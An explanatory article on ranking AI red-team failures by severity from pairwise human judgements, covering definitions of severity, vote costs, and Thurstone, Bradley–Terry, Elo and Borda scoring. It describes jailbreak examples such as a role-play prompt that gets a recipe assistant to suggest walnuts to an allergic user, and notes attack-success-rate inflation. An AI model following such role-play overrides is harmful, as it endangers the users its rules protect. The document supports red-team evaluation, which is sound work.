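# Ranking adversarial test cases by severity from pairwise human judgements, and the sample sizes required

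## Test cases, raters and comparisons

Pairwise severity ranking orders a set of failures from the worst to the most trivial. Raters judge which of two failures is worse, and a statistical procedure turns their answers from many such pairs into a single list. For AI systems, the failures come from red teaming, which *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities, typically in a controlled setting and in collaboration with the developer.

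A red teamer writes inputs that aim to provoke a failure. A test case is one of these inputs, together with the response to it if the raters see one. Suppose a supermarket runs a recipe assistant that is instructed never to suggest an ingredient to which the customer has declared an allergy. In one test case, a tester declares a walnut allergy, then asks the assistant to play a grandmother who thinks allergies are a fad and to share her brownie recipe. The assistant gives a recipe that contains walnuts. In another, a tester persuades the assistant to promise a half-price voucher that does not exist. Both are failures, but most people would fix the allergy failure first.

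Ranking test cases takes a method because real pools are large. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) ran 726 prompts by 26 professional red teamers on four AI models, producing 2,904 responses to judge, and then repeated this with the models' successors. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) started from 27,870 prompts in public collections of jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards). They filtered the prompts, ran the rest on eight models, discarded refusals and harmless answers, and still had 6,380 failures.

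The obvious use for an order is deciding what to fix first. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on two models of the AI developer Anthropic, after learning that Amazon researchers had got one of them past its safeguards. Anthropic tested the method, found that less capable models could identify the same software vulnerabilities, and classed the jailbreak as minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's account of the affair, notes that developers have no agreed standard for which findings to treat as most urgent, and governments none for when to act. (Anthropic is hardly a neutral judge of its own jailbreaks, but a dispute of this kind is hard to settle without a common order.)

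A severity ranking also helps a team choose cases for its regression suite, the tests it reruns on each new version to check that old failures have not come back. It helps identify the worst cases too, which somebody usually has to report to managers, regulators or the public. But priority depends on more than severity. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026), which models what happens when AI finds software flaws faster than people can fix them, also considers how easily an attacker could reach and exploit a flaw and how much the business depends on the affected system.

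A team could ask raters to score each case on its own. Ford and colleagues collected 82,256 such ratings on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful". The argument for comparing cases instead is that people may agree on an order without agreeing on numbers. *AI Harmonics* (2025) suggests, without measuring it, that annotators who all rank bodily harm above financial loss, and financial loss above minor inconvenience, would likely disagree about whether the two steps are equally large. Some evidence for comparisons comes from search engines. *Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits* (Yan, Craswell and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which people judged pairs of search results faster and more accurately than single results.

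### From a pool to an order

The first step is to choose the pool of test cases to rank. Near-duplicates in the pool waste votes. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) assigns two incidents to the same failure mode if the same specific mechanism would detect or prevent both, and "be more careful" does not count as a mechanism. A team that groups its pool this way can show raters one case per mode, preferably the worst. It should also remove cases in which nothing went wrong. Yan and colleagues assume an equivalent filter for search results, because comparing two irrelevant items would be pointless.

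Next, the team writes the question for the raters. Severity means how bad a test case is on a criterion stated to the raters, and a different criterion can give a different order. *HarmProfile* (2026) asks which response is more harmful, defined as giving more actionable dangerous information. By that criterion, the walnut brownies case might well rank below a dull, accurate answer about picking locks.

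The rater then sees two cases side by side. It helps to hide which model wrote which response and to shuffle their positions, as OpenAI did for the human reviewers in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). Canesse and colleagues drew their pairs at random. The alternative is a duelling bandit, an algorithm that uses the votes so far to choose the next pair.

A rater's answer is called a comparison, or vote. *HarmProfile* lets raters answer "tie", but Yan and colleagues did not because, they argued, there is no universal definition of "nearly equal". They told their raters to look for a meaningful difference, however minor.

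A statistical model then aggregates the votes by giving each test case a severity score, with the scores set to fit the votes as closely as possible. Sorting the test cases by score gives the ranking. Canesse and colleagues used Elo, the chess rating scheme, which raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's after each match.

Finally, the team needs a rule for when to stop collecting judgements. Canesse and colleagues found in a preliminary analysis that scores settled after roughly 40 matches per case, so they required at least 50 matches. Other teams stop when the money runs out, or when their statistical method guarantees a correct answer with some stated probability. Canesse and colleagues did not rely on the ranking alone, and read the top 200 cases for each model themselves and kept 50.

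### What a vote measures

Suppose 20 raters each compare the walnut case with the voucher case, and 14 judge the walnut case worse. The win probability of the walnut case over the voucher case is the chance that a randomly drawn vote judges the walnut case worse. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) estimates it by the share of votes won, here 14/20 = 0.70, which leaves 0.30 for the voucher case. The gap is the distance of the win probability from one half, here 0.20.

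The smaller the gap, the harder a pair is to settle. At a gap of 0.5, every vote goes the same way, so one is enough. At a gap of zero, the votes fall like tosses of a fair coin, and no number of votes will show which case is worse. Even 14 votes out of 20 leave some doubt, since a fair coin tossed 20 times comes up heads 14 or more times in about 6% of trials.

Yan and colleagues say that votes on the same pair differ because raters make mistakes, through distraction, misunderstanding or lack of training, and because they hold different opinions. Better training can reduce the mistakes but not the differences of opinion, so hiring good raters does not guarantee large gaps.

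### Full order, top k or tiers

A team should decide what it wants from the votes before it collects any, because that choice governs the cost.

A full order puts every case in its correct position. In a pool of 1,000, this includes settling which case is the 612th worst and which is the 613th. Those two are probably almost equal in severity, so separating them would take many votes, and it is hard to think of a decision that would depend on their order.

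The top k is the set of the k worst cases, say the 20 that the engineers can fix this month. Votes then have to separate those 20 from the other 980, and the order among the 980 does not matter. This can still take many votes if the 20th and 21st cases are nearly equal in severity, unless the team will accept either one in the top 20.

Tiers sort failures into a few severity bands, which suits a policy that sets a response for each band. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) adapts four levels from an American military safety standard. Failures in the two highest levels always go to a human, the next level gets periodic sampling, and software handles the lowest. Such a policy doesn't require ranking failures within a band, so votes matter only near the boundaries between bands. Tiers can also be assigned without comparisons. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale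 for jailbreaks with five bands, from none to critical, in which an assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores.

Whatever the goal, a team with a large pool cannot have every pair judged many times. A pool of n cases contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the pool. Yan and colleagues paid crowdworkers nearly 36 cents per vote, which gives an idea of the bill:

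| Test cases | Pairs | Votes at ten per pair | Cost at 36 cents a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 450 | $162 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 49,500 | $17,820 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 4,995,000 | $1,798,200 |

Specialists who can judge a software exploit would charge a good deal more than crowdworkers.

Judging only some of the pairs reduces the number of votes needed. Each vote compares two cases, so the minimum of 50 matches per case in *PatchBench* requires 25 votes per case, or about 160,000 votes for all 6,380 cases. Judging every pair within each model once would have taken more than 2.5 million votes. At the price Yan and colleagues paid, 160,000 human votes would still cost over $57,000.

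Judging only some pairs means inferring the rest, and the inference can go wrong in three ways. First, raters are inconsistent with themselves and with one another, and even wording can sway them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports harm ratings 100 points apart for prompts with the same dangerous content in different words. Second, preferences can be non-transitive. If most raters judge A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, no order agrees with all three majorities. Third, raters can drift, so the same pair can get different votes in June than in March, but the standard methods in the survey by Busa-Fekete and colleagues assume fixed win probabilities.

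### Where the evidence comes from

No published study appears to have ranked AI red-team cases by severity from human pairwise votes, with or without a duelling bandit choosing the pairs. *PatchBench* comes closest, but its votes came from a language model. So did those in *HarmProfile* and in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), which covers all 231 pairs among 22 harmful outcomes.

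A language model may be a poor substitute for human raters. In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (Atil, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), 17 pairs of students ranked the responses of three small models to each of 984 prompts by harmfulness, and three large models did the same. On a 0-to-1 measure of agreement between rankings, the large models scored 0.53 to 0.60 with the students and 0.70 to 0.79 with one another. Those models date from 2024, and newer ones may agree more closely with people. The scores in *PatchBench* settled after 40 matches with a machine as judge, and a mixed pool of human raters might need more.

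People have judged AI output in large numbers, but not to rank test cases by severity from pairwise comparisons. *HEART* (2026), a test of emotional support in conversation, used 42,000 pairwise comparisons by annotators to rank AI models and human writers, not test cases. Atil and colleagues also compared models, to find the most harmful one. OpenAI's reviewers saw two responses side by side but scored each one separately for safety, from 0 to 3.

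The rest of the evidence has to come from other fields. Software security is the closest in purpose. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains how the designers of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard for grading software vulnerabilities, sorted 15 million possible descriptions of a vulnerability into 270 sets. They asked experts to compare descriptions representing the sets, then computed an order from least to most severe. The main example of duelling bandits with human raters is the work of Yan and colleagues, who collected over 10,000 votes on search results. Further evidence comes from people who compared crimes, offensive comments and school work.

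Vote counts from these fields may be too low for red-team cases. Most adults can say which of two comments is more offensive, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that ordinary annotators may lack the expertise to judge how much harm text about nuclear reactors or software exploits could do.

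## What "more severe" means

Which case is more severe, the walnut recipe or the false voucher, depends on whether raters should count how often each harm is likely to happen. The recipe could put a customer in hospital, but few customers with a nut allergy will ask for brownies from a role-played grandmother. Thousands of shoppers might try the voucher trick once they hear about it, though each use costs the supermarket only a few pounds.

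For a severity ranking, they should not. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened, on a criterion stated to the raters. People easily confuse it with four other quantities:

| Quantity | Question | Walnut case |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad would the harm be if it happened? | A serious allergic reaction, possibly fatal |
| Likelihood of harm | How probable is the harm? | Low, since an allergic customer has to ask in this way and then eat the brownies |
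| Risk | What do severity and likelihood come to together? | Unclear without a figure for likelihood |
| Ease of attack | How much skill and effort does it take to provoke the failure? | Two messages and no technical skill |
| Attack success rate | What share of attempts provoke it? | 30%, if 30 attempts in 100 produce walnuts |

The European Union's AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. A harm with a severity of 1,000 and a probability of 1 in 10,000 then carries the same risk as a harm with a severity of 1 and a probability of 1 in 10.

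Software security has long tried to keep severity and risk apart. The US government's National Vulnerability Database states on its *Vulnerability Metrics* page that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". FIRST, the non-profit that owns the standard, defines a Base score in its specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023). This score covers what is true of a flaw everywhere and assumes a reasonable worst-case impact. Users can then adjust it for whether attackers are exploiting the flaw and for how much their own organisation depends on the affected system. FIRST's user guide describes only the score with both adjustments as much closer to risk.

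Even the CVSS Base score combines harm with ease of attack. A flaw that attackers can reach over the internet scores higher than one that requires physical access to the machine because more people could exploit it, which concerns likelihood rather than harm. FIRST leaves each organisation to consider separately the number of customers affected, the money lost and any threat to life. Most raters would think of those things first, so a red team that takes the term "severity" from CVSS may find that its raters understand it differently.

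A leaderboard can use much the same statistics as a severity ranking to measure how easy an attack is. In LMSYS's online game *RedTeam Arena*, players try to get a model to say a "bad word". Each round counts as a match between the player and a model-prompt pair. If the player's score is a, the model's b and the prompt's c, the player wins with probability e^a / (e^a + e^(b + c)). A high prompt score means that players usually fail, so the top prompt is the most difficult one, even though it may involve nothing worse than a rude word.

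An attack success rate counts all successful attacks equally, however severe they are. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades the actions of hijacked AI agents on seven levels, by whether they are reversible, whether they reach another party and whether they expand the agent's privileges. One defence had an attack success rate of zero but still allowed a leak to another party through a tool it did not filter.

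### Seriousness "as judged"

Defining severity as the badness of a harm leaves open who decides how bad it is. In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), the psychologist L. L. Thurstone measured the seriousness of crimes "as judged", rather than by their objective consequences or by norms. He accepted that the judges, several hundred students, might be quite wrong by an objective standard. He asked them to underline whichever crime in a pair they thought more serious, and to guess if the two seemed equal. He gave them definitions of the crimes but not of "serious".

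A red team can also define severity as judged by raters, but the ranking then reflects those raters' views, and other raters may produce a different one. The definition is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who the raters are. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, surveyed 1,696 people in eight countries about 66 kinds of content and found that the kinds people considered most severe varied significantly by country.

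Raters also cannot judge the severity of a response they cannot check. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) noticed this while labelling model responses in *What Counts as Attack Success?*. An annotator who programs can tell whether a piece of code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. A team should recruit raters who can check the responses or state the relevant facts beside each case ("this code runs and deletes the database").

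### The prompt and the response

An alarming request can draw a harmless answer, so raters need to know which of the two they are judging. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) measured how often the two differ in severity. Trained annotators wrote 1,250 prompts covering hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm at four levels of severity: safe, low, medium and high. Each prompt went to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with content filters off. Annotators then labelled the prompts and responses independently on the same scale. Hu and colleagues compared the highest level each reached in any category.

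The response was less severe than the prompt in 61% of pairs, equally severe in 36% and more severe in 3%. Judging by the published counts, 364 of the 447 equally severe pairs were safe prompts with safe responses. Annotators rated 344 prompts as high severity, but only seven responses. A team that ranked these prompts without their responses would fill the top of its list with cases where the model had mostly behaved well.

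It would also miss failures that follow safe prompts. Of the 40 responses more severe than their prompts, 32 followed a safe prompt, although 29 of those 32 were rated only "low". The exact percentages depend on the mix of prompts, which the annotators deliberately balanced, so these figures do not describe ordinary traffic. But in a further test on 600 public prompts and six models, graded by a model, 87% of harmful prompts drew a less severe response, close to the 89% in the human-labelled set.

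The scale grades how explicit and detailed a text is, which explains some ratings that look odd. In one safe prompt, the user remarked that the thumbscrew was a torture instrument in early modern Europe. The model explained how the device crushed fingers, and its response scored medium for violence. In another case, a user listed some bondage gear and the model gave safety advice, such as keeping handcuffs loose, which raised the score from medium to high. If raters were asked which response could hurt somebody, most would probably put both of these near the bottom.

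### From success rates to votes

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates do not support the conclusions drawn from them. They say a comparison is meaningful if it has conceptual coherence, meaning that the two rates estimate quantities it makes sense to compare, and measurement validity, meaning that each rate measures what it is supposed to.

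Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence is a study that reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own jailbreak method and 0.31 for a rival. The study's own method drew 392 responses to each harmful request and kept the most promising one, while the rival method drew only one. If one response succeeds 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. To show the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high randomness setting. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests.

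Validity can fail because the judge who decides whether an attack succeeded makes mistakes. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failed attacks that the judge counts as successes. The expected measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). Suppose two models both have a true rate of 0.5, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. The measured rate is 0.60 for the first model if its TPR is 0.90 and its FPR is 0.30, and 0.46 for the second if its TPR is 0.76 and its FPR is 0.16. This difference comes entirely from the judge's errors.

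Wan and colleagues found a real case of this kind when they applied eight automated evaluators to the same 1,040 responses. One evaluator gave success rates of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while another gave 3.5% and 7.7%. A human annotator found similar rates for the two models, 4.2% and 5.0%. The evaluators used partly different criteria, but some of the disagreement was due to error. For example, one evaluator flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

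Coherence is easier to achieve with severity votes because a rater answers one question about both cases at once. It can still fail if the team shows the worst of 392 responses to one prompt beside the only response to another. The vote is then a fair comparison of the two responses but a poor guide to which prompt is more dangerous. Scores from separate rankings are not directly comparable, since each score is relative to its own pool and question.

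Almost the same validity problem arises when human raters are the judges. Suppose a gory story and a dry chemical recipe are equally severe on the stated criterion, but the story gets 65% of the votes because it is more unpleasant to read. Collecting 10,000 votes instead of 100 would only make the team more confident in a difference that doesn't exist. Such errors change the ranking only if they inflate some kinds of case more than others, so a team should compare a sample of votes with expert judgements separately for each kind of harm. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend a similar check for automated judges, with accuracy reported for each model and attack method.

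Thurstone's definition equates severity with what a stated group of raters thinks, so the group as a whole cannot be wrong about it, and the only remaining worry is whether the sample represents the group. The definition is not very useful to a team that wants to prevent injuries, because that team needs its raters to be right about injuries.

### Hard pairs and the wording of the question

Red-teaming research often leaves its criterion unstated. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition of harmfulness and 23 gave none. They also point out that judges may be answering either of two questions: whether the model did what the request asked, and whether the result could cause harm. Bomb instructions that would not work score high on the former and low on the latter. So does a joke in reply to a request for fake news, at least if the judge is lenient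 about compliance. (Llama 3 answered one such request with a story about pirates who demanded a victim's underwear.)

Some evidence suggests that wording changes results, though it doesn't come from severity votes. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave an AI attacker 45 versions of real red-teaming instructions and ran 22,500 attacks. Instructions that defined the harm explicitly were associated with lower success rates, and instructions with examples were associated with higher ones. Because the study tested an AI attacker, it is only an analogy for how wording might affect human raters.

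For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when experts named their top three concerns, but 20th on severity. The difference in wording may not explain the whole gap, because experts rated severity only for risks in their own field but could name any risk as a concern.

The voucher case is a likely minor harm, and the walnut case is an unlikely grave one. Raters would tend to pick the walnut case if asked "Which would be worse if it happened?" and the voucher case if asked "Which is more likely to harm somebody this month?" They could pick either if asked "Which should we fix first?", because they have to guess how often each failure occurs and perhaps how hard it is to repair.

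Even when raters are asked which test case would be worse, they need to know which outcome to imagine. For the walnut recipe, the most likely outcome is that the customer spots the walnuts and closes the page, while the worst conceivable one is a death. The "reasonable worst case" in CVSS is a sensible middle course if raters have enough detail to apply it. When a published vulnerability has no details, the National Vulnerability Database assumes the worst and scores it 10 out of 10. Raters who did the same would push vaguely described test cases to the top of the ranking.

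If the team wants to rank by risk, it can estimate likelihood from usage logs instead of asking raters to guess. But it should not simply multiply that likelihood by a severity score, because scores from votes reflect how consistently raters judge one case worse than another, not how much harm separates them. Nearly everybody would call losing £11 worse than losing £10, so the two could end up far apart on the scale. A safer method is to sort cases into severity tiers and then order the cases within each tier by likelihood.

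**Harm to one person against slight harm to many.** Suppose the recipe assistant gives bad advice about preserving beans to one customer, who gets botulism and spends months in hospital. In another test case, it writes a newsletter recipe with too much sweetener, and 200,000 readers have a stomach ache for an hour. The bean advice is clearly the answer to "Which is worse for the person worst affected?", but raters will disagree on "Which does more harm in total?" Some will add up the stomach aches, which come to almost 23 years, and others will say that no number of stomach aches outweighs months in hospital. The question can be worded to specify whether the number of people affected matters, but that won't settle the moral disagreement.

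The newsletter hurts 200,000 people through a single response, so that number counts toward severity. If 200,000 customers each received the recipe in a separate chat, the number would instead measure how often the failure occurs, which counts toward likelihood.

Severity also depends on who is affected. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that existing severity scales do not adjust for this, even though a chatbot that reinforces delusions poses a different danger to a user who already has psychosis. The walnut recipe is harmless to most people, so it would rank near the bottom of the list if raters were asked "How bad would this be for a typical user?", but near the top if they were asked "How bad would this be for the user in the conversation?"

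Which of two responses raters judge more severe can depend on the question they are asked. Suppose one response tells a teenager how to hide self-harm from their parents, and another is a convincing text message from a fake bank. If asked which is more upsetting to read, raters will tend to choose the self-harm advice, since a fraudulent message has to look ordinary to work. If asked which would cost its victims more money, they will tend to choose the fraud. If asked which could do more lasting damage to a person, they will probably choose the self-harm advice, though some will think of people who lost their life savings.

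Jiang and colleagues asked three questions about each kind of content: how large a fine the poster deserved, how much Facebook should spend to remove the post immediately, and how upsetting it was. The size of a fine depends partly on how much the poster is to blame, so someone might refuse to fine a distressed person for a post about self-harm but still want the post removed within minutes.

Putting different kinds of harm on a common scale does not remove the difficulty of comparing them. Saeri and colleagues defined "catastrophic" as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Taken literally, that equates one death with $100,000, which many raters would reject if asked directly. They acknowledge that their anchors may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

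### One overall question or several

A team can ask one question about overall severity, or a separate question about each dimension, such as physical injury, financial loss and the number of people affected. A single question takes less work. With five dimensions, raters give five answers per pair, and the team has to combine five rankings before it can decide what to fix. An overall question also lets raters weigh things that no one thought to list. Saeri and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason why their experts' concerns differed from their severity ratings.

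Asking about each dimension separately can show why raters disagree. It also lets a team send each question to people who can answer it, with programmers judging whether an exploit works and ordinary users judging how distressing a message is. If managers later decide that privacy should count for more, the team can change the weights without collecting new votes. Mixing several dimensions in one question can also make preferences non-transitive.

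But the weights need a basis, and adding up scores may be the wrong way to combine dimensions. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as harmful only if it is unsafe, relevant to the request and useful for carrying it out. The paper reports that AI judges tend to overrate responses that agree to help but offer nothing useful. A simple sum similarly overrates irrelevant or useless responses by giving them credit for their other qualities.

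Separate rubrics for each topic don't make different kinds of harm comparable either. *BingoGuard* (2025), a content-moderation system, has a four-level severity rubric for each of 11 topics, based on seven dimensions. On one dimension, discussion of a harmful act is level 1, general instruction level 2, detailed instruction level 3 and actionable instruction level 4. That helps order two fraud cases, but it doesn't establish that level 3 fraud is as bad as level 3 self-harm. Somebody still has to compare across topics, and a direct vote is a reasonable way to do it.

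For most teams, a single overall question is probably the better default, with questions about individual dimensions asked on a sample of pairs to find out what influences the votes. The overall question could read: "Suppose the user in each conversation acts on the response. Which response would do more harm, considering the reasonable worst outcome for everyone affected? Ignore how hard the response was to obtain and how often it is likely to occur." For an AI agent that has already acted, the question should be about the action instead.

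## Turning votes into severity scores

Votes are counts for pairs, such as 14 out of 20, but a ranking needs one number for each test case. Thurstone worked out a way to convert such counts into scores in his 1927 study of crimes. He listed 19 offences, from vagrancy to homicide, and gave all 171 possible pairs to 266 students at the University of Chicago. No pair had more than five answers missing.

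He assumed that a lopsided vote implies a greater distance than a close one. If 90% of judges say that crime A is worse than crime B, and 55% say that B is worse than C, then A and B are further apart than B and C. To work out how much further, he supposed that a crime's apparent seriousness varies around an average each time a judge considers it, following the bell-shaped normal curve. The difference in apparent seriousness between two crimes then follows a normal curve too, and the judge picks A whenever A seems more serious at that moment.

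The share of votes for A is therefore the fraction of the area under the curve that lies above zero. A table of the normal curve converts that share into a distance, measured in standard deviations of the difference. A's 90% against B gives 1.28 and B's 55% against C gives 0.13, so A and B are about ten times as far apart as B and C. Thurstone did this for every pair and combined each crime's distances from all the others into one scale value.

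Distances from different pairs are in the same unit only if the spread (standard deviation) is the same for every pair. Thurstone assumed this because the calculation was unwieldy otherwise, though he admitted that the assumption was theoretically unsatisfactory. It could easily fail for test cases. Raters may largely agree about the walnut recipe but disagree widely about a cruel joke about a politician. Two cases one unit apart would split the votes 84 to 16 if the spread were one unit, but only 69 to 31 if it were two. The method would wrongly assign a smaller difference in severity to the second split.

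The theory describes one judge repeating the same comparison many times, but he also had to apply it to 266 people who each made it once. He called this a weak point. With many judges, the spread includes disagreement between people as well as each person's own inconsistency.

Thurstone checked the scale by using it to predict the votes. From the scale values of seduction (2.273) and forgery (1.562), he predicted that 83% of the students would call seduction worse, and 82% did. But for this check he estimated a separate spread for each crime. With the equal spreads he used to build the scale, the same two values predict only 76%. Some other predictions were wrong by six or seven percentage points, and a few by eight or nine. The scale also put the two worst crimes in the opposite order from the direct vote. Because he was predicting the same votes that had produced the scale, the check shows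 that the votes were fairly consistent with one another but doesn't test whether the scale would predict new ones.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Most rankings from pairwise votes now use the Bradley–Terry model, which works with odds instead of the normal curve. Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than a dozen ways to derive it.

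One of the simplest, which I. J. Good published in 1955, assumes that odds multiply. Suppose the odds are 2 to 1 that a vote calls A worse than B, and 3 to 1 that a vote calls B worse than C. Then the odds that a vote calls A worse than C should be 6 to 1, or a win probability of 86%. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition:

log-odds(A over C) = log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C)

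Quantities that add up like this behave like distances along a line, so each case can have a position on the line. That position is its severity score, λ. The log-odds of a vote equal the difference between two scores, which gives a win probability of

p(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(λi − λj))

Equal scores give a win probability of 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88%, and 3 gives 95%.

Bradley–Terry assumes that raters' odds multiply, which is not guaranteed. Another derivation makes it easier to compare with Thurstone's model. Suppose a rater's impression of a case comes from many small details. If the rater responds to the average of the details, the impressions follow a normal curve, which gives Thurstone's model, while responding to the strongest detail gives Bradley–Terry. Bradley–Terry seems plausible for severity, since one dangerous line in a long, dull response may decide the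 vote. But the choice rarely matters much because the two models usually fit the same data very similarly, as Hamilton and colleagues note.

The usual way to find the scores is maximum likelihood, which picks the scores that make the observed votes as probable as possible. Let c(ij) be the number of votes that call case i worse than case j. The quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood, the sum over all pairs of

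c(ij) × ln p(i over j) + c(ji) × ln p(j over i)

At the maximum, its slope with respect to every score is zero. That condition simplifies to one equation for each case:

votes won by i = sum over j of (votes on the pair i, j) × p(i over j)

The fitted scores must predict exactly as many wins for each case as it had. For a given set of comparisons, the scores therefore depend only on each case's total number of wins, so a win against the most severe case in the pool counts no more than a win against the mildest.

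Computers can solve these equations iteratively with Zermelo's method. Every case starts with a strength (e^λ) of 1. The computer then calculates a new strength for each case i by dividing its wins by the sum, over its opponents j, of (votes on the pair) / (strength of i + strength of j), and repeats this until the strengths stop changing. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) notes that the method reaches the same solution, up to a common multiple, from any positive starting strengths if every case is connected to every other by a chain in which each case won at least one vote against the next.

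A case that wins all its votes breaks this condition. Raising its score always makes the votes more probable, so the score has no finite best value. This could well happen to the most severe case in a red-team pool. A common remedy is to add a small penalty on large scores, as *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) does when it refits its ratings of AI models. The score is then finite, but its size depends on the penalty, so the team shouldn't read much into the gap between its score and the next case's.

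### Elo and the order of the votes

Elo uses the same curve but updates the scores after each vote instead of fitting all the votes together. If case A has a score of R(A) and case B a score of R(B), A's expected result is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

After the vote, A's new score is R(A) + K × (S − E), where S is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and K sets the step size. B's score moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. Suppose A has 1,500 points, B has 1,400 and K is 16. A's expected result, E, is 0.64, so A gains about 6 points if it wins and loses about 10 if it loses.

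The three scales differ mainly in their units. One Bradley–Terry unit is about 174 Elo points:

| Share of votes | Thurstone distance | Bradley–Terry difference | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.13 | 0.20 | 35 |
| 65% | 0.39 | 0.62 | 108 |
| 75% | 0.67 | 1.10 | 191 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 2.20 | 382 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 4.60 | 798 |

*New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (2026) derives the Elo update from maximum likelihood. Each vote moves the scores slightly in the direction that makes that vote more probable. But if the step size K is fixed, the steps don't shrink as votes accumulate, so the scores keep moving and recent votes count for more than old ones.

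The order of the votes can have a large effect on Elo scores. Suppose A and B start level, K is 32, and A wins 13 of 20 votes. That win rate corresponds to a 108-point lead in the table. Under Elo, though, A finishes 34 points behind B if its 13 wins all come first, and 203 points ahead if they all come last. Real votes would be better mixed, but their order would still affect the result.

In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of vote order by simulating 1,000 votes between two AI models and reshuffling them many times. The scores were stable when one model had a true win probability of 0.6 or more. Near 0.5, a single ordering often failed to show which model was better, especially with a large K. Averaging the scores over at least 100 orderings largely removed the instability.

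Averaging did not remove the dependence on K. In one simulation with three models, the second had a true win probability of 0.51 against the third. After averaging, the second model finished 19 points below the third with K at 1, but 8 points above it with K at 16.

A stored test case doesn't change, so a team gains nothing by giving recent votes more weight, as Elo does for chess players, who improve and decline. *am-ELO* (2025) recommends replacing Elo's running update with a maximum-likelihood fit, which doesn't depend on the order of the votes. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website that made the same change. Visitors vote on pairs of anonymous AI responses, and the site switched from Elo to Bradley–Terry scores because they are better for statistical estimation. A team with a fixed pool of test cases should also use Bradley–Terry scores, unless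 it has a reason not to keep the individual votes.

### The Borda score

The Borda score of a test case is its average win probability against all the other cases. It doesn't assume a normal curve or that odds multiply. If every pair has the same number of votes, the score is the share of its votes that the case won. Bradley–Terry then gives the same order, since it depends on the same win totals.

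The two can differ when some pairs have more votes than others. A case that raters mostly compared with trivial failures will win a large share of its votes, so treating that share as a Borda score will overrate the case's severity. Bradley–Terry adjusts for the strength of the opponents, but only as well as the model fits. Chiang and colleagues also give more weight to votes on pairs that the site shows less often, so that the scores reflect all pairs equally.

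The Borda score is an average over the pool, so it changes when the pool changes. Suppose a pool of four cases has Borda scores from 0.20 to 0.78, and the team adds ten trivial cases that lose every vote against the original four. The lowest of the four original scores rises to 0.82 and the highest to 0.95, even though nobody has changed their judgement of those four cases.

The case with the highest average can still lose a majority of its votes against another case. Suppose X wins 60% of votes against Y and 55% against Z, while Y wins 90% against Z. X wins a majority against both, but its Borda score is 0.575 and Y's is 0.65. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, Bradley–Terry also ranks Y first.

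### Four cases worked through

Suppose a team collects 20 votes on each pair from a pool of four test cases. Each row shows how often that case won:

| Case | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Votes won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 13 | 16 | 18 | 47 of 60 |
| B | 7 | – | 13 | 16 | 36 of 60 |
| C | 4 | 7 | – | 14 | 25 of 60 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 6 | – | 12 of 60 |

Dividing each total by 60 gives the Borda scores. The Bradley–Terry scores come from the method above, shifted so that they average zero. Standard errors, which measure how far a score might be off because the votes are only a sample, are in brackets:

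| Case | Borda score | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.78 (0.05) | 1.04 (0.24) |
| B | 0.60 (0.06) | 0.35 (0.22) |
| C | 0.42 (0.06) | −0.29 (0.22) |
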